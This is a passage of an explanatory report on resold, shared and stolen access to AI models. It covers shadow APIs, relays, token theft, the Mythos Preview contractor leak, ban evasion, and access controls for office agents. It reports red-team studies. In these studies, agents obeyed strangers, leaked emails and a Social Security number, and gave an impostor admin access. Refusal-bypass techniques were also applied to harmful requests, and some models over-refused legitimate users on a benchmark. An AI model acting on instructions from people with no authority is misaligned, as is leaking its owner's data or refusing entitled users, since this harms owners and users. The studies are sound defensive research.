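Outside researchers have bought resold access to find out what customers get. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined what it calls shadow APIs. An API is an interface through which a program sends requests to a model. The reseller claims that a shadow API gives the same output as the official one, but sells access through its own credentials, serves countries that the provider does not, and does not disclose where it sends the requests.

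The researchers started with papers that two leading AI conferences had accepted in 2024. Among 2,113 papers with public code, they found 92 projects that used a language model through an API, and 21 of these (23 per cent) used at least one shadow API. They then searched the code-hosting site GitHub for the same services, and repeated the search with each new service until they found no more. In total, they found 17 shadow APIs and 187 papers that had used them. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of those papers.

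The 187 papers do not show how common the practice is, because Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched specifically for papers that used these services. The 23 per cent figure is a better guide, with a margin of error of about nine points, but it applies only to researchers who publish code of this kind. Most of the researchers who wrote the 187 papers worked in places such as China, where providers restrict access. They probably bought access because they could not get the official service, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues do not treat buying it as misconduct in itself.

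Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished the paper. A provider trying to find out who made a request would often have no reliable contact to ask.

Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models through each of three popular services, using software that identifies a model from how it answers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the result did not match the advertised model. Two services sold a model as GPT-5 whose answers most resembled those of a small open model. On services the team had set up itself, the software had been right 96 per cent of the time and had wrongly flagged honest services 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, false alarms would account for fewer than one of the 11 mismatches.

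Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of medical exam questions correctly through the official API but about 37 per cent through the three services, even though the software identified the right model each time. The researchers suspect that the services reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

#### The safety comparison

To test safety, the team took 150 harmful requests from two standard collections and disguised them with four known techniques for getting past refusals. Another model then scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, with 1 the most harmful. With one technique, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.68 through the shadow APIs. With another, GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 through the official API and 0.04 through one of the shadow APIs.

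The second result is a doubling from a very low base, and a gap of 0.02 would matter little in practice. The larger gap is in the opposite direction, perhaps because a weaker model gives less useful answers to both harmful and harmless requests. The results show that a buyer cannot count on the safeguards of the advertised model, but not that resold access is generally less safe. This matters in a pool, where request-level safeguards are often the only ones left.

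The researchers sent the same requests by both routes but did not test account-level limits, such as whether a service would sell to a 13-year-old or to someone a provider had banned. Few sellers seem likely to ask about age or past bans, since Okta found that many required no personal information to open an account.

### Answers, permissions and bills from relay services

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, through 20 resellers, which it calls relays. The researchers found the services through chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches, and kept those with an English interface that accepted a bank card or PayPal. Okta believes Chinese-language services outnumber English-language ones, so the sample probably leaves out much of the trade. The researchers grouped the services by price and did not check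 whether the model providers had authorised them, so some may be legitimate resellers.

#### Answers

For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models usually did not. They asked each question five times through the official API and through each relay. Answers differed from the official ones at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so the link with price is suggestive but unproven.

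They repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Five that had differed from the official answers no longer did, and two that had matched now differed. One check is therefore weak evidence of what a customer will receive next month. When the team simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of a cheaper OpenAI model, the test detected the substitution only 4 per cent of the time.

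#### Tool permissions

An application can tell a model not to use tools, such as a web search or a program that runs commands. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls (requests to use a tool) despite this instruction. A fifth returned two search calls although the researchers had offered it no tools. One relay returned 24 of the 30 calls that broke the instruction. None appeared in the second round, and the official APIs returned none in either round.

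The researchers did not carry out any of these calls, and they could not tell whether a relay had changed the request or the model behind it had ignored the instruction. The finding matters most for delegated access, because a software agent that carried out such a call would act with the account holder's permissions. Wu and colleagues recommend that applications block forbidden calls themselves, which is sensible with or without a reseller. They also checked 3,332 answers to programming requests and confirmed no harmful additions.

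#### Billing

Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. For one question, the official count was 36, while three relays reported about 4,400. The relays may have added long hidden instructions to each request or changed the count. The researchers could check account balances at only one of the five, and that relay charged for the extra tokens.

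Hidden instructions would be a safety problem as well as an expense, since they could make the model more or less cautious without the customer knowing. The study could not establish whether any relay did this.

One relay disabled three of the researchers' keys after the model refused a request on safety grounds. The operator gave no known reason, but may have feared that the provider would ban the relay's accounts. If so, the threat of bans gives some resellers a reason to police their customers, which would partly restore a limit that pooling had weakened.

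### Telling stolen access from shared access

Some people use accounts they have stolen. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analysed data that criminals posted for free on 2 August 2026 to advertise their paid service. Malicious software had copied the data from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. Okta searched it for API keys and for session tokens, the codes that keep a browser signed in. Someone with a valid session token can often use the account without a password or a code sent to a phone.

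Okta found 561 tokens for Anthropic accounts on 404 computers, and 164 of them had not expired when the criminals posted the data. It also found 24 working API keys for four AI services. An unexpired token may still be unusable if the account holder has signed out everywhere or the provider has cancelled it.

Okta concludes that most of the infected computers contained AI-related tokens, but only by counting Google and Microsoft logins, which also open email and many other services. Anthropic's tokens appeared on about 7 per cent of the computers. The data covers only infected computers, so it doesn't measure what share of AI accounts criminals have stolen.

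In a provider's records, a thief's login and a friend's login may look the same, since both can appear as a new device in a new place. Which remedies work depends on whether the account holder agreed to the access. A victim of theft will help the provider remove the thief, so cancelling the tokens and changing the password can solve the problem. A holder who shared the login willingly will let the friend back in. In a reseller's pool, the holder may be an invented person or the reseller itself, so asking the holder whether they recognize the new device is useless.

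Victims who are billed by usage have a strong financial reason to report theft. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect billed $25,000 and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million. Someone with a flat-rate subscription would get no such warning, and might notice only unfamiliar conversations or that they had reached a usage cap early. Kirk, who works for Okta, also points out that stolen accounts make it harder for investigators to trace other crimes to their source.

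Okta found resold access discounted by 70 to 90 per cent, and lists price, regional restrictions and anonymity among the reasons people buy it. Some buyers may not realise that they are breaking a provider's rules, because the sellers' websites look professional. Two sellers accidentally exposed their customer numbers, 881 for one and below 1,000 for the other. Both customer bases were much larger than the groups of three to six strangers who split a subscription in the Korean study, but far smaller than the networks that Anthropic described.

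Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated attempts to register with an AI video company, from 251 network addresses. Its technical report dates these attempts to the three years up to July 2026, or about 90 a day, but Kirk's summary puts them within a single month, or about 3,500 a day. Okta sells some of the protections it recommends, which is another reason to treat its larger numbers with caution.

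One of its recommendations, tying each session token to the device that received it, would help distinguish theft from sharing. Some browsers can now do this, so that a copied token does not work on another device, but each website has to add support. If providers adopted it widely, thieves would gain much less from copying tokens, and a larger share of the remaining logins from unfamiliar devices would come from people the account holder had given the password to.

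## Case reports of access that reached the wrong people

Records of resold access count accounts and exchanges but rarely show how a particular person got in. Two cases from 2026 show this more clearly. In the first, people used a restricted Anthropic model through access meant for contractors. In the second, someone OpenAI had banned turned out to have used another ChatGPT account.

### The Mythos Preview case

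On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of unknown flaws in testing, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access through Project Glasswing to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

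Two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since launch day. It relied on documents and one person who asked for anonymity. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that Bloomberg received screenshots and a live demonstration.

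The forum's members collect information about unreleased AI models. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, one member had permission to use Anthropic's models through a company for which they had evaluated them as a contractor. This member seems to have been Bloomberg's source. If so, the source knew the facts first-hand but also had a reason to make the group look harmless. The source said that the members were curious and meant no damage, had sent no cybersecurity requests, and kept to simple tasks such as building websites, and that they could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

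An Anthropic spokesperson told CBS News on 22 April that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, the systems in which an outside contractor works for Anthropic (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). The company had detected no breach beyond that environment and no effect on its own systems. At that point it had not confirmed that the access had occurred.

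#### How the investigation apparently ended

The likely outcome appeared in August, in Anthropic's risk report on its own models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, after an outside tip in April, Anthropic found that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key and had used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been exposed for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. It says that nobody took the model itself, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

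The Next Web does not link these contractors to the group in Bloomberg's story, but the month, the model, the vendors and the two weeks all match. The match is less close on one point, because Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote on 23 April in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. Bloomberg may have been describing the situation before Anthropic acted.

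| Claim | Basis in April | Anthropic's report in August |
|---|---|---|
| People used Mythos Preview without permission | Anonymous source, screenshots and a demonstration | Confirms this for a few contractors |
| Access began on launch day | Anonymous source | Fits an exposure of about two weeks |
| The route ran through a contractor | Anonymous source; Anthropic was investigating | Confirms this |
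| The users belonged to a private online group | Anonymous source | No confirmation in the press account |
| They avoided cybersecurity tasks | Anonymous source | No confirmation in the press account |
| The access did not reach Anthropic's own systems | Anthropic | Repeats this in more detail |

In Bloomberg's version, a contractor's access spread to friends, while in the August version, contractors went beyond their own jobs. Keys that worked only for each contractor's assigned models would have helped in either case, because nobody could have used them to reach other models.

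Anthropic responded quickly, ninety minutes after an outsider contacted it, but it had apparently not noticed the access for about two weeks before that. If the group really built only simple websites, a monitor looking for cyberattacks would have found nothing. The better clue was that someone was using a model that was not part of their job.

The security executive David Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. To illustrate with invented figures, if 2,000 people have access and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of passing it on in a given month, there is about an 86 per cent chance that at least one will do so that month. But the leak reportedly came through a contractor, not a Glasswing partner, so a shorter list of partners might not have prevented it.

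### Fifty thousand people with the filters off

The August report also describes a much larger failure on the same platforms, where contractors rate and test answers from Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters are supposed to block help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging for all traffic on these platforms. About 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

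These filters checked only messages that arrived by certain routes, like a classifier that runs only on teen accounts. Anthropic had delegated access to contractors on a very large scale and left their vetting to outside vendors. It admits that many vendors' screening could not have stopped people seeking such weapons.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had one of its models search every message people had sent during those 11 months. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

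This is better evidence than most case reports because it covers all the traffic, not only the part that reached a newspaper. But Anthropic concedes that a vendor could probably have hired a malicious person as a red-teamer. That person's requests would be among the red-teaming conversations, most of which staff did not read. If three of the 378 conversations had come from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have missed all three about 78 per cent of the time. The search also examined what people asked, so it could not reveal whether a contractor had lent the login to someone else.

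Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist, and has raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low.

### A ban and a second account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. CP24 (2026) reports that the victims were her mother and 11-year-old half-brother, a teacher's aide, and five pupils aged 12 and 13. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

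O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. OpenAI's software detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". CP24 cites a Wall Street Journal report that her posts had included scenarios of gun violence and alarmed staff.

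OpenAI's existing system for catching banned people who open new accounts missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The company discovered her second ChatGPT account only after the police had published her name, and then gave that account to the police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

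Although the user opened a new account rather than sharing one, the case belongs here because it has the same cause as a borrowed login. OpenAI had banned her account, and she continued on another. O'Leary's letter does not say when the user opened the second account or what she wrote there. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said in February that the police had her transcripts and that a public inquiry might eventually release them. Without them, outsiders cannot judge whether the second account, or the ban, made any difference to what she did.

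A borrowed account would have been harder to find, because a relative's account is in the relative's name and may hold years of their history. OpenAI seems to have found the second account by searching for the attacker's name, and that search would probably have missed an account registered to someone else. The police might still have found a borrowed account, because they were examining electronic devices, which can show who was using a login better than a provider's records can.

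#### What OpenAI promised

O'Leary promised that OpenAI would get better at detecting people who return after a ban, giving priority to the most dangerous, and would regularly review the thresholds at which software flags violent activity. OpenAI would also set up a direct contact with Canadian police and point distressed users to local helplines. It had already relaxed its criteria for contacting the police to cover users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025.

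Eby called this "cold comfort" for the families. He argued that AI companies should not set their own thresholds and asked for a national minimum standard for reporting.

Of these promises, earlier contact with the police would do the most to address the weakness of bans, because the police can still visit someone who gets around a ban by using another account. But looser criteria for contacting the police will also bring more harmless people to their attention, such as a novelist working on a violent scene or a teenager venting after a fight. OpenAI now notifies linked parents of bans, but this could not have helped here because it introduced parental controls three months after it closed this account.

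### How cases become public

A case report can prove that a route to access exists. After April 2026, nobody can reasonably argue that a vendor's staff would never use a restricted model outside their work. A good report can also show who failed to notice. In these two cases, Anthropic learned the crucial fact from an outside tip and OpenAI learned it from a police announcement.

Neither case helps to estimate how often this happens. An estimate would require knowing how many contractors had access and how many misused it, including those who weren't caught. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could reach Mythos, China must have done so too, but that is a guess, and the case is no evidence for it.

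Companies also decide what to publish. Anthropic disclosed the contractor failures partly to encourage other developers to look for the same gaps, but the report redacts another incident entirely. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. If fewer cases are reported at other companies, that may be because they disclose less.

Families disclose the least. If the son on the family tablet has a disturbing conversation on his mother's account, the case becomes public only if she notices that something is wrong, realises that her account gave him looser settings, and tells someone outside the family, which means admitting that she let him use it. A journalist, lawyer or regulator must then take an interest. If the chances of these four steps were, say, one in five, one in four, one in ten and one in 50, one case in 10,000 would become public.

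Suppose that in one year there are ten contractor leaks and 10,000 cases of a child coming to some harm on a parent's account. If newspapers reported five of the leaks and one of the family cases, the leaks would get five times as many stories, although the family cases were 1,000 times as common. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why press coverage is a poor guide to which problem is bigger.

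Whether a case comes to light also depends on the kind of harm. A stolen key can run up a huge bill and a mass killing leads to a police investigation, but weeks of bad dieting advice lead to neither.

### What would document a household case

Neither Mythos nor Tumbler Ridge involves a child using a parent's login, but two cases are far too few to suggest that no such case has reached a court or regulator. A convincing case would need to show that the account belonged to an adult, that the child wrote the messages, that the teen settings would have changed the answers, and that the answers contributed to the harm.

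Registration records can settle whose account it was. What the child says happened, the times of the messages and the family's devices can help establish who was typing. It is harder to show whether teen settings would have made a difference, because somebody would have to send the same messages to a teen account on the same version of the product, which the company may have replaced by the time a court asks. The date of the harm also matters, because harm on a parent's account before ChatGPT had teen settings would not be a case of leakage.

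Proving that the answers contributed to the harm is hardest, because a child in distress may have been talking to friends, reading forums and using several chatbots during the same weeks.

A lawsuit might not reveal that an account was shared either. A family suing a provider has little reason to stress that the child was using the mother's login, since the company could reply that the family had broken its terms. The company has good reason to raise it, so a search of court records should cover the company's defence as well as the family's complaint.

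Helplines and regulators that take complaints about children's safety online could collect milder cases by asking whose account the child was using. Their records would not show how common these cases are, because the worried parents who contact them are not a random sample, but they would include families who would never go to court or speak to a reporter.

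## Shared seats, service keys and AI agents in organisations

Unlike most families, an employer can often tell who used an AI system at a given time, because it knows who its staff are and can make each of them sign in. But the provider learns only what the employer passes on, which may be a name for every request or one name for a whole department.

### One seat, several employees

A seat is a paid place on a subscription that the provider intends for one person. For example, a design studio might buy one ChatGPT seat in the name of Maria, its office manager, and let five people use it. OpenAI gets Maria's name, email address and payment details when she opens the account. When a colleague signs in with her password, OpenAI may see an unfamiliar device, but that is weak evidence of sharing because Maria may own several devices. OpenAI then records the colleague's questions under Maria's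 name.

If one of the studio's five people leaves for a competitor, that person can still read what the others write until somebody changes the password. Some of the Korean offices that Song and colleagues studied had written rules for shared logins, but such rules don't remove a former employee's access.

With single sign-on, ChatGPT sends each employee to their employer's login system, where they sign in with their work details. That system sends back a signed message naming the employee, and ChatGPT opens that person's account. Each employee has a separate OpenAI account, and the employer can cut off someone who leaves by closing their work login.

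Single sign-on also makes people more reluctant to lend their accounts. The login that opens ChatGPT usually opens the employee's email and payslips too, so lending it is a workplace version of the all-or-nothing lending that cryptographers proposed. Single sign-on does not stop a colleague from using ChatGPT on an unlocked laptop.

The main obstacle to individual seats is price. If a seat costs $25 a month, a five-person studio pays $25 to share one and $125 to give everyone their own. A better login system will not stop a studio from sharing to save money. Providers could help by selling cheap seats to people who ask only a few questions a week.

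### One key, many customers

Suppose a tutoring company builds a homework app on OpenAI's model. Pupils sign in to the app, so only the tutoring company has a record of them. The app sends each question to OpenAI with the tutoring company's key. OpenAI sees only the key, the question and the address of the company's server, so it cannot tell whether two worrying questions sent an hour apart came from one pupil or two.

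OpenAI began sorting requests to GPT-5 by risk when it launched the model, and it currently restricts users mainly for suspicious biological or chemical activity. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high threshold, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it stops the whole organisation's access to the model, so one pupil's requests could make the app unavailable to everyone.

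End-user identifiers reduce this risk. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI asks developers to send a "safety identifier" with each request, a code that stays the same for each user. It recommends creating the code by hashing the user's name or email address, which scrambles it the same way every time. According to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, this replaces an older field called "user". When a request looks suspicious, OpenAI can hold back the answer while it runs more checks. If it is confident that someone has broken its rules, it blocks that person's identifier without blocking other users.

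The identifier links a request to an account in the app, and OpenAI has to trust the app to report it truthfully. This works well for an honest company with a few dishonest customers. But a reseller who wants to hide its customers has no reason to identify them truthfully, and OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. Even a careful developer can leave gaps, because the developer has to send the identifier separately through each of OpenAI's interfaces for text, images and voice.

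A blocked pupil can also escape the block by registering with another email address and getting a new code, unless the app's sign-up process prevents it. OpenAI tells developers to prevent this, and suggests requiring a login, linking it to an existing account such as Gmail, or asking for a credit card or identity document. For people who have not signed in, OpenAI accepts a code for each session, so a block may last only until the next visit.

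Mistaken blocks are harder to undo because OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. If it wrongly blocks a biology student, the app can restore the student's access only by issuing a new identifier, which it must not do for someone who deserved the block. OpenAI could fix this with an appeal process that reinstates the old identifier.

An identifier doesn't include the user's age, so OpenAI can't learn from it that a pupil is 13. Two sisters who share a login to the app also share an identifier. Hashing protects privacy less than it seems to, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for matches. A developer can prevent this by adding a secret value to the address before hashing it, but then no provider could recognise a banned person who moves to another app.

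Many apps reach the models through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several providers. One gateway's documentation warns that requests without an identifier all reach the provider under a single identity, so one user's violation can get the whole account blocked. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes passing these identifiers to Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI.

### Agents that other people can instruct

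An AI agent can send email, edit files and run programs, which makes it much more useful than a chatbot to an office manager. Suppose Maria connects one to her mailbox and the studio's files and lets colleagues message it in the team chat. At this point, the provider knows that Maria owns the agent.

A client then emails to ask for some drawings. The agent sends the email's text to the model under Maria's key. The provider can see that the request came from Maria's agent, but the client's email prompted it. If the model decides to send the drawings, the agent does so with Maria's permissions, and the file system records that Maria opened them. An end-user identifier would not reveal that the request began with the client, because it would also identify Maria.

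#### Two weeks with strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when people other than the owner give them orders. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to email, chat and a computer. Four ran on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner and its own virtual computer, and could rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

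The agents often obeyed people who had no authority over them. Non-owners got them to run commands, list files and transfer data, mostly for no purpose that served the owner. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, including senders and subject lines, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that person. Another refused a direct request for its owner's Social Security number, but later handed over whole emails that contained it, along with bank and medical details.

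The agents did refuse some requests, such as those for their configuration files. One also declined to arrange a meeting with its owner because the request seemed suspicious, but gave away the owner's private email address while doing so. This suggests that the agents reacted to how alarming a request sounded and paid much less attention to whether the person had any right to make it.

In one experiment, a researcher pretended to be an agent's owner. The agent noticed the deception in a conversation where it could compare the person's permanent account code with earlier messages. In a new private conversation without that history, it accepted the claim, deleted its own stored files and gave the impostor administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account code into the agent's instructions, which would help on one chat service but is harder when an agent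 works across several.

Another case showed how much the owner's presence matters. A researcher used guilt to get an agent to agree to leave its own chat server. For more than an hour the agent repeated that it would leave, but it stayed and kept replying to people. When the owner told it to stay, it agreed at once.

Shapira and colleagues show that these failures happen with capable models in a realistic setting, but they did not try to measure how often. Their participants set out to break the agents, the software was at an early stage, and the agents had far more freedom than a sensible company would allow. An office would probably see fewer failures, since most colleagues are not trying to cause trouble, but its files would be more valuable.

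#### Telling users apart

A benchmark gives more useful evidence on failure rates. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a set of simulated office tasks. In one task, the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database, that only certain users may see. Another model plays the users, some of whom falsely claim to have permission. A privacy score from 0 to 100 measures how well the model kept information from users without permission, and a usefulness score on the same scale measures how well it served users with permission.

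| Model | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

The two scores have to be read together, since a model that refused everybody would get 100 for privacy and 0 for usefulness. The OpenAI models came closest to that, almost never leaking anything but failing about four in ten legitimate requests. An employee who is repeatedly refused has a good reason to borrow a login that works. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the best balance of privacy and usefulness.

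Privacy protection also weakened as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 for privacy in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth, so a company that tested it with one question per user would have seen almost no problem. In a separate task, models had to follow the user with more authority when instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94 per cent of the time when users agreed and 87 per cent when they did not.

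All the offices and secrets were invented, but the people Yang and colleagues asked to rate 60 of the cases found them plausible, with an average score of 4.2 out of 5. The 26 models do not include GPT-6, which may do better. Standard chat formats don't distinguish between users, so the researchers had to write each person's name into the text, where it is easy to fake.

#### Checks outside the model

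A company can protect secrets with ordinary software instead of relying on the model. In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) put such software around four models and ran the same office tasks. Before the model sees anything, one program looks up what each user may know. Another determines whose instructions take priority. The model then handles each person's request in a separate conversation. A final program searches every answer for protected information and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds any.

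All four models then had perfect privacy scores. Just as importantly, the usefulness score of DeepSeek's model rose from 0.60 to 0.99 on a scale of 0 to 1, probably because the model no longer had to work out who was entitled to what. A GPT model's score rose from 0.26 to 0.59, but it still failed many legitimate requests.

The perfect privacy scores were almost guaranteed, because Fan and colleagues counted a leak when an answer contained one of the protected phrases, and their final program blocks answers that contain those same phrases. If the secret were a salary of $58,400, the program would allow the answer "a little under sixty thousand", and the researchers would not count it as a leak. The method should work well for account numbers and passwords, but much less well for a manager's opinion of an employee.

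The software also has to identify who sent each message. In these tests, the researchers labelled each message with the simulated user who had written it. If Maria lends her login to a colleague, the software will still protect the studio's files from other people, but the colleague will have the same access as Maria.

A related design in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) keeps a separate conversation, memory and record of tool use for each user, so that one person's messages cannot influence what the agent does for another. This is a sensible default for a shared office agent, but teams would still need some common memory because colleagues often share an agent to work on the same thing.

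#### Permissions that name a person and expire

The agents in the two-week experiment could use every tool they had for anyone who persuaded them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the tools an agent can use from what it has permission to do with them. The user gives the agent a grant, which passes on part of the user's authority for one task under stated conditions, and the agent needs separate approval for sensitive steps. Maria might let the agent read one client's folder until Friday but require it to get her approval before sending anything outside the studio.

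*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way to record which user an agent is acting for. Each user has a personal key and a role, such as owner, member or guest. The agent software has its own code, which never represents a user. Before the agent acts, a program on a separate machine checks the user's key and role and allows or denies the action. A guest's request in the team chat would therefore have the guest's permissions instead of Maria's.

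The client's email is a harder case because the agent reads Maria's mailbox on her behalf, so an action prompted by the email may still use her key. Personal keys separate the people who talk to an agent directly, but they do not by themselves stop a message from steering an agent that is working for someone else. Requiring Maria's approval before anything leaves the studio would catch this, if she reads what she approves.

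Approvals are a burden, so designers have to choose which actions need them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientists with three settings. In the first, the agent only suggests changes. In the second, which is the default, it makes routine changes and asks about riskier ones. In the third, it acts without asking. Under the default, the agent edits files in the project folder freely but must ask before it writes elsewhere in the user's files, partly because it could otherwise change its own permissions. That rule would have helped in the two-week experiment, where an impostor got an agent to rewrite its own instructions.

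Expiry is hard to handle because a long task can outlast the permission for it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tests this by withdrawing the owner's approval after an agent has prepared its work but before it publishes. Some agents get no signal, some get a notice and some can look up the current status. An agent that checked its permission only at the start could publish something an hour after the owner withdrew approval. The safest arrangement is for the system that receives the work to check the permission again just before publishing, without relying on the agent.

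Researchers have built few of these protections into working systems. Chen and colleagues found an implemented response for only 32 of the 118 risks in their review (27 per cent), and nothing that reliably stopped an invalid approval from leading to a real action. Common standards may help, and Shapira and colleagues report that the American standards agency NIST made the identity and authorisation of agents priorities in an initiative announced in February 2026.

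### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber combines more of these measures than any arrangement described so far. OpenAI's models normally refuse some security work because the techniques that find a weakness also help attackers, but vetted security professionals get fewer refusals. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. According to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, most companies should start with Blue, which is for internal defensive work. Red is for more advanced tasks and requires separate approval.

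OpenAI's terms for organisations are in *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian edition of an application form whose legal terms are in English. OpenAI approves particular "access credentials", which are the organisation's ID, its keys and the IDs of specific users. The table shows what each requirement connects and what it leaves open.

| Requirement | What it connects | What it leaves open |
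|---|---|---|
| Government ID check on the applicant | A real person and the application | Who uses the access afterwards |
| Approved organisation, keys and user IDs | The access and named accounts | Whether the named employee is typing |
| Ban on giving credentials or capabilities to third parties | The customer and a legal duty | Sharing that nobody notices |
| Duty to report suspected misuse at once | What the customer knows and OpenAI | Misuse that the customer misses or hides |
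| Hardware passkey, for individual members | The account and a physical key | A holder who lends the key |

#### Checking an organisation

An identity check on an organisation covers only the person who fills in the form and some basic information about the business. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI announced checks against government documents in April 2025. Such a check makes it harder for a criminal to invent a security firm, but it doesn't cover a firm's other employees, so OpenAI also needs the list of approved users.

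The contract gives the firm good reasons to supervise them. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its credentials, which would include a software agent's actions. If somebody breaks the terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs from outside claims, and the usual limit on its liability does not apply. OpenAI can also suspend access without a refund. A security firm with a reputation to protect will probably take this seriously.

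Contractors still pose a problem, as the Mythos case showed for Anthropic. OpenAI's terms allow the customer's "own personnel" and exclude third parties unless OpenAI agrees in writing. A freelance tester could count as personnel or as a third party, depending on how the main agreement treats contractors. The terms for government customers are clearer and let contractors use the access only for approved government work.

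OpenAI also asks organisations to use the approved workspace only for internal security work and to keep it separate from customer products. For programs that use its models through a key, OpenAI says an owner of the organisation must switch on access to the restricted capabilities for a particular project, and the program must ask for it in each request. Otherwise, the normal refusals apply, so an employee who uses the company's key for something else doesn't get those capabilities by accident.

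A project key is still a piece of text that anyone can copy. OpenAI also restricts GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialised security models, to a list of permitted network addresses. A copied key then fails outside those addresses, but it still works for anyone inside the customer's network. OpenAI could reasonably extend this restriction to its other security models.

#### The passkey rule

OpenAI has imposed stricter sign-in rules on individual members because they have no employer to manage their logins. A passkey is a secret stored on a device. It proves to a website that the device is present without being sent, so a fake login page cannot collect it as it would a password.

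OpenAI tightened its login rules over several months. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced on 30 April that individual members who used the most capable security models would need OpenAI's strongest login settings from 1 June. A passkey stored in software was enough at first, but members needed one stored on a physical device from 1 September, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to comply.

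Yubico, which sells the keys, describes the mandate in *Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) as covering all members of the programme. But OpenAI applies it to individuals, and organisations join through a separate process. In April, OpenAI said organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on resisted fake login pages, which is a promise from the customer rather than a test by OpenAI.

The key must be a separate physical device. OpenAI does not accept a passkey saved on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager. Nobody can copy the secret off the key, and when a member registers it, the key sends signed information about its model. The settings that come with it disable passwords and login codes sent by email or text message, shorten sessions and send an alert after each login. Members who lose all their keys and recovery codes may lose the account for good.

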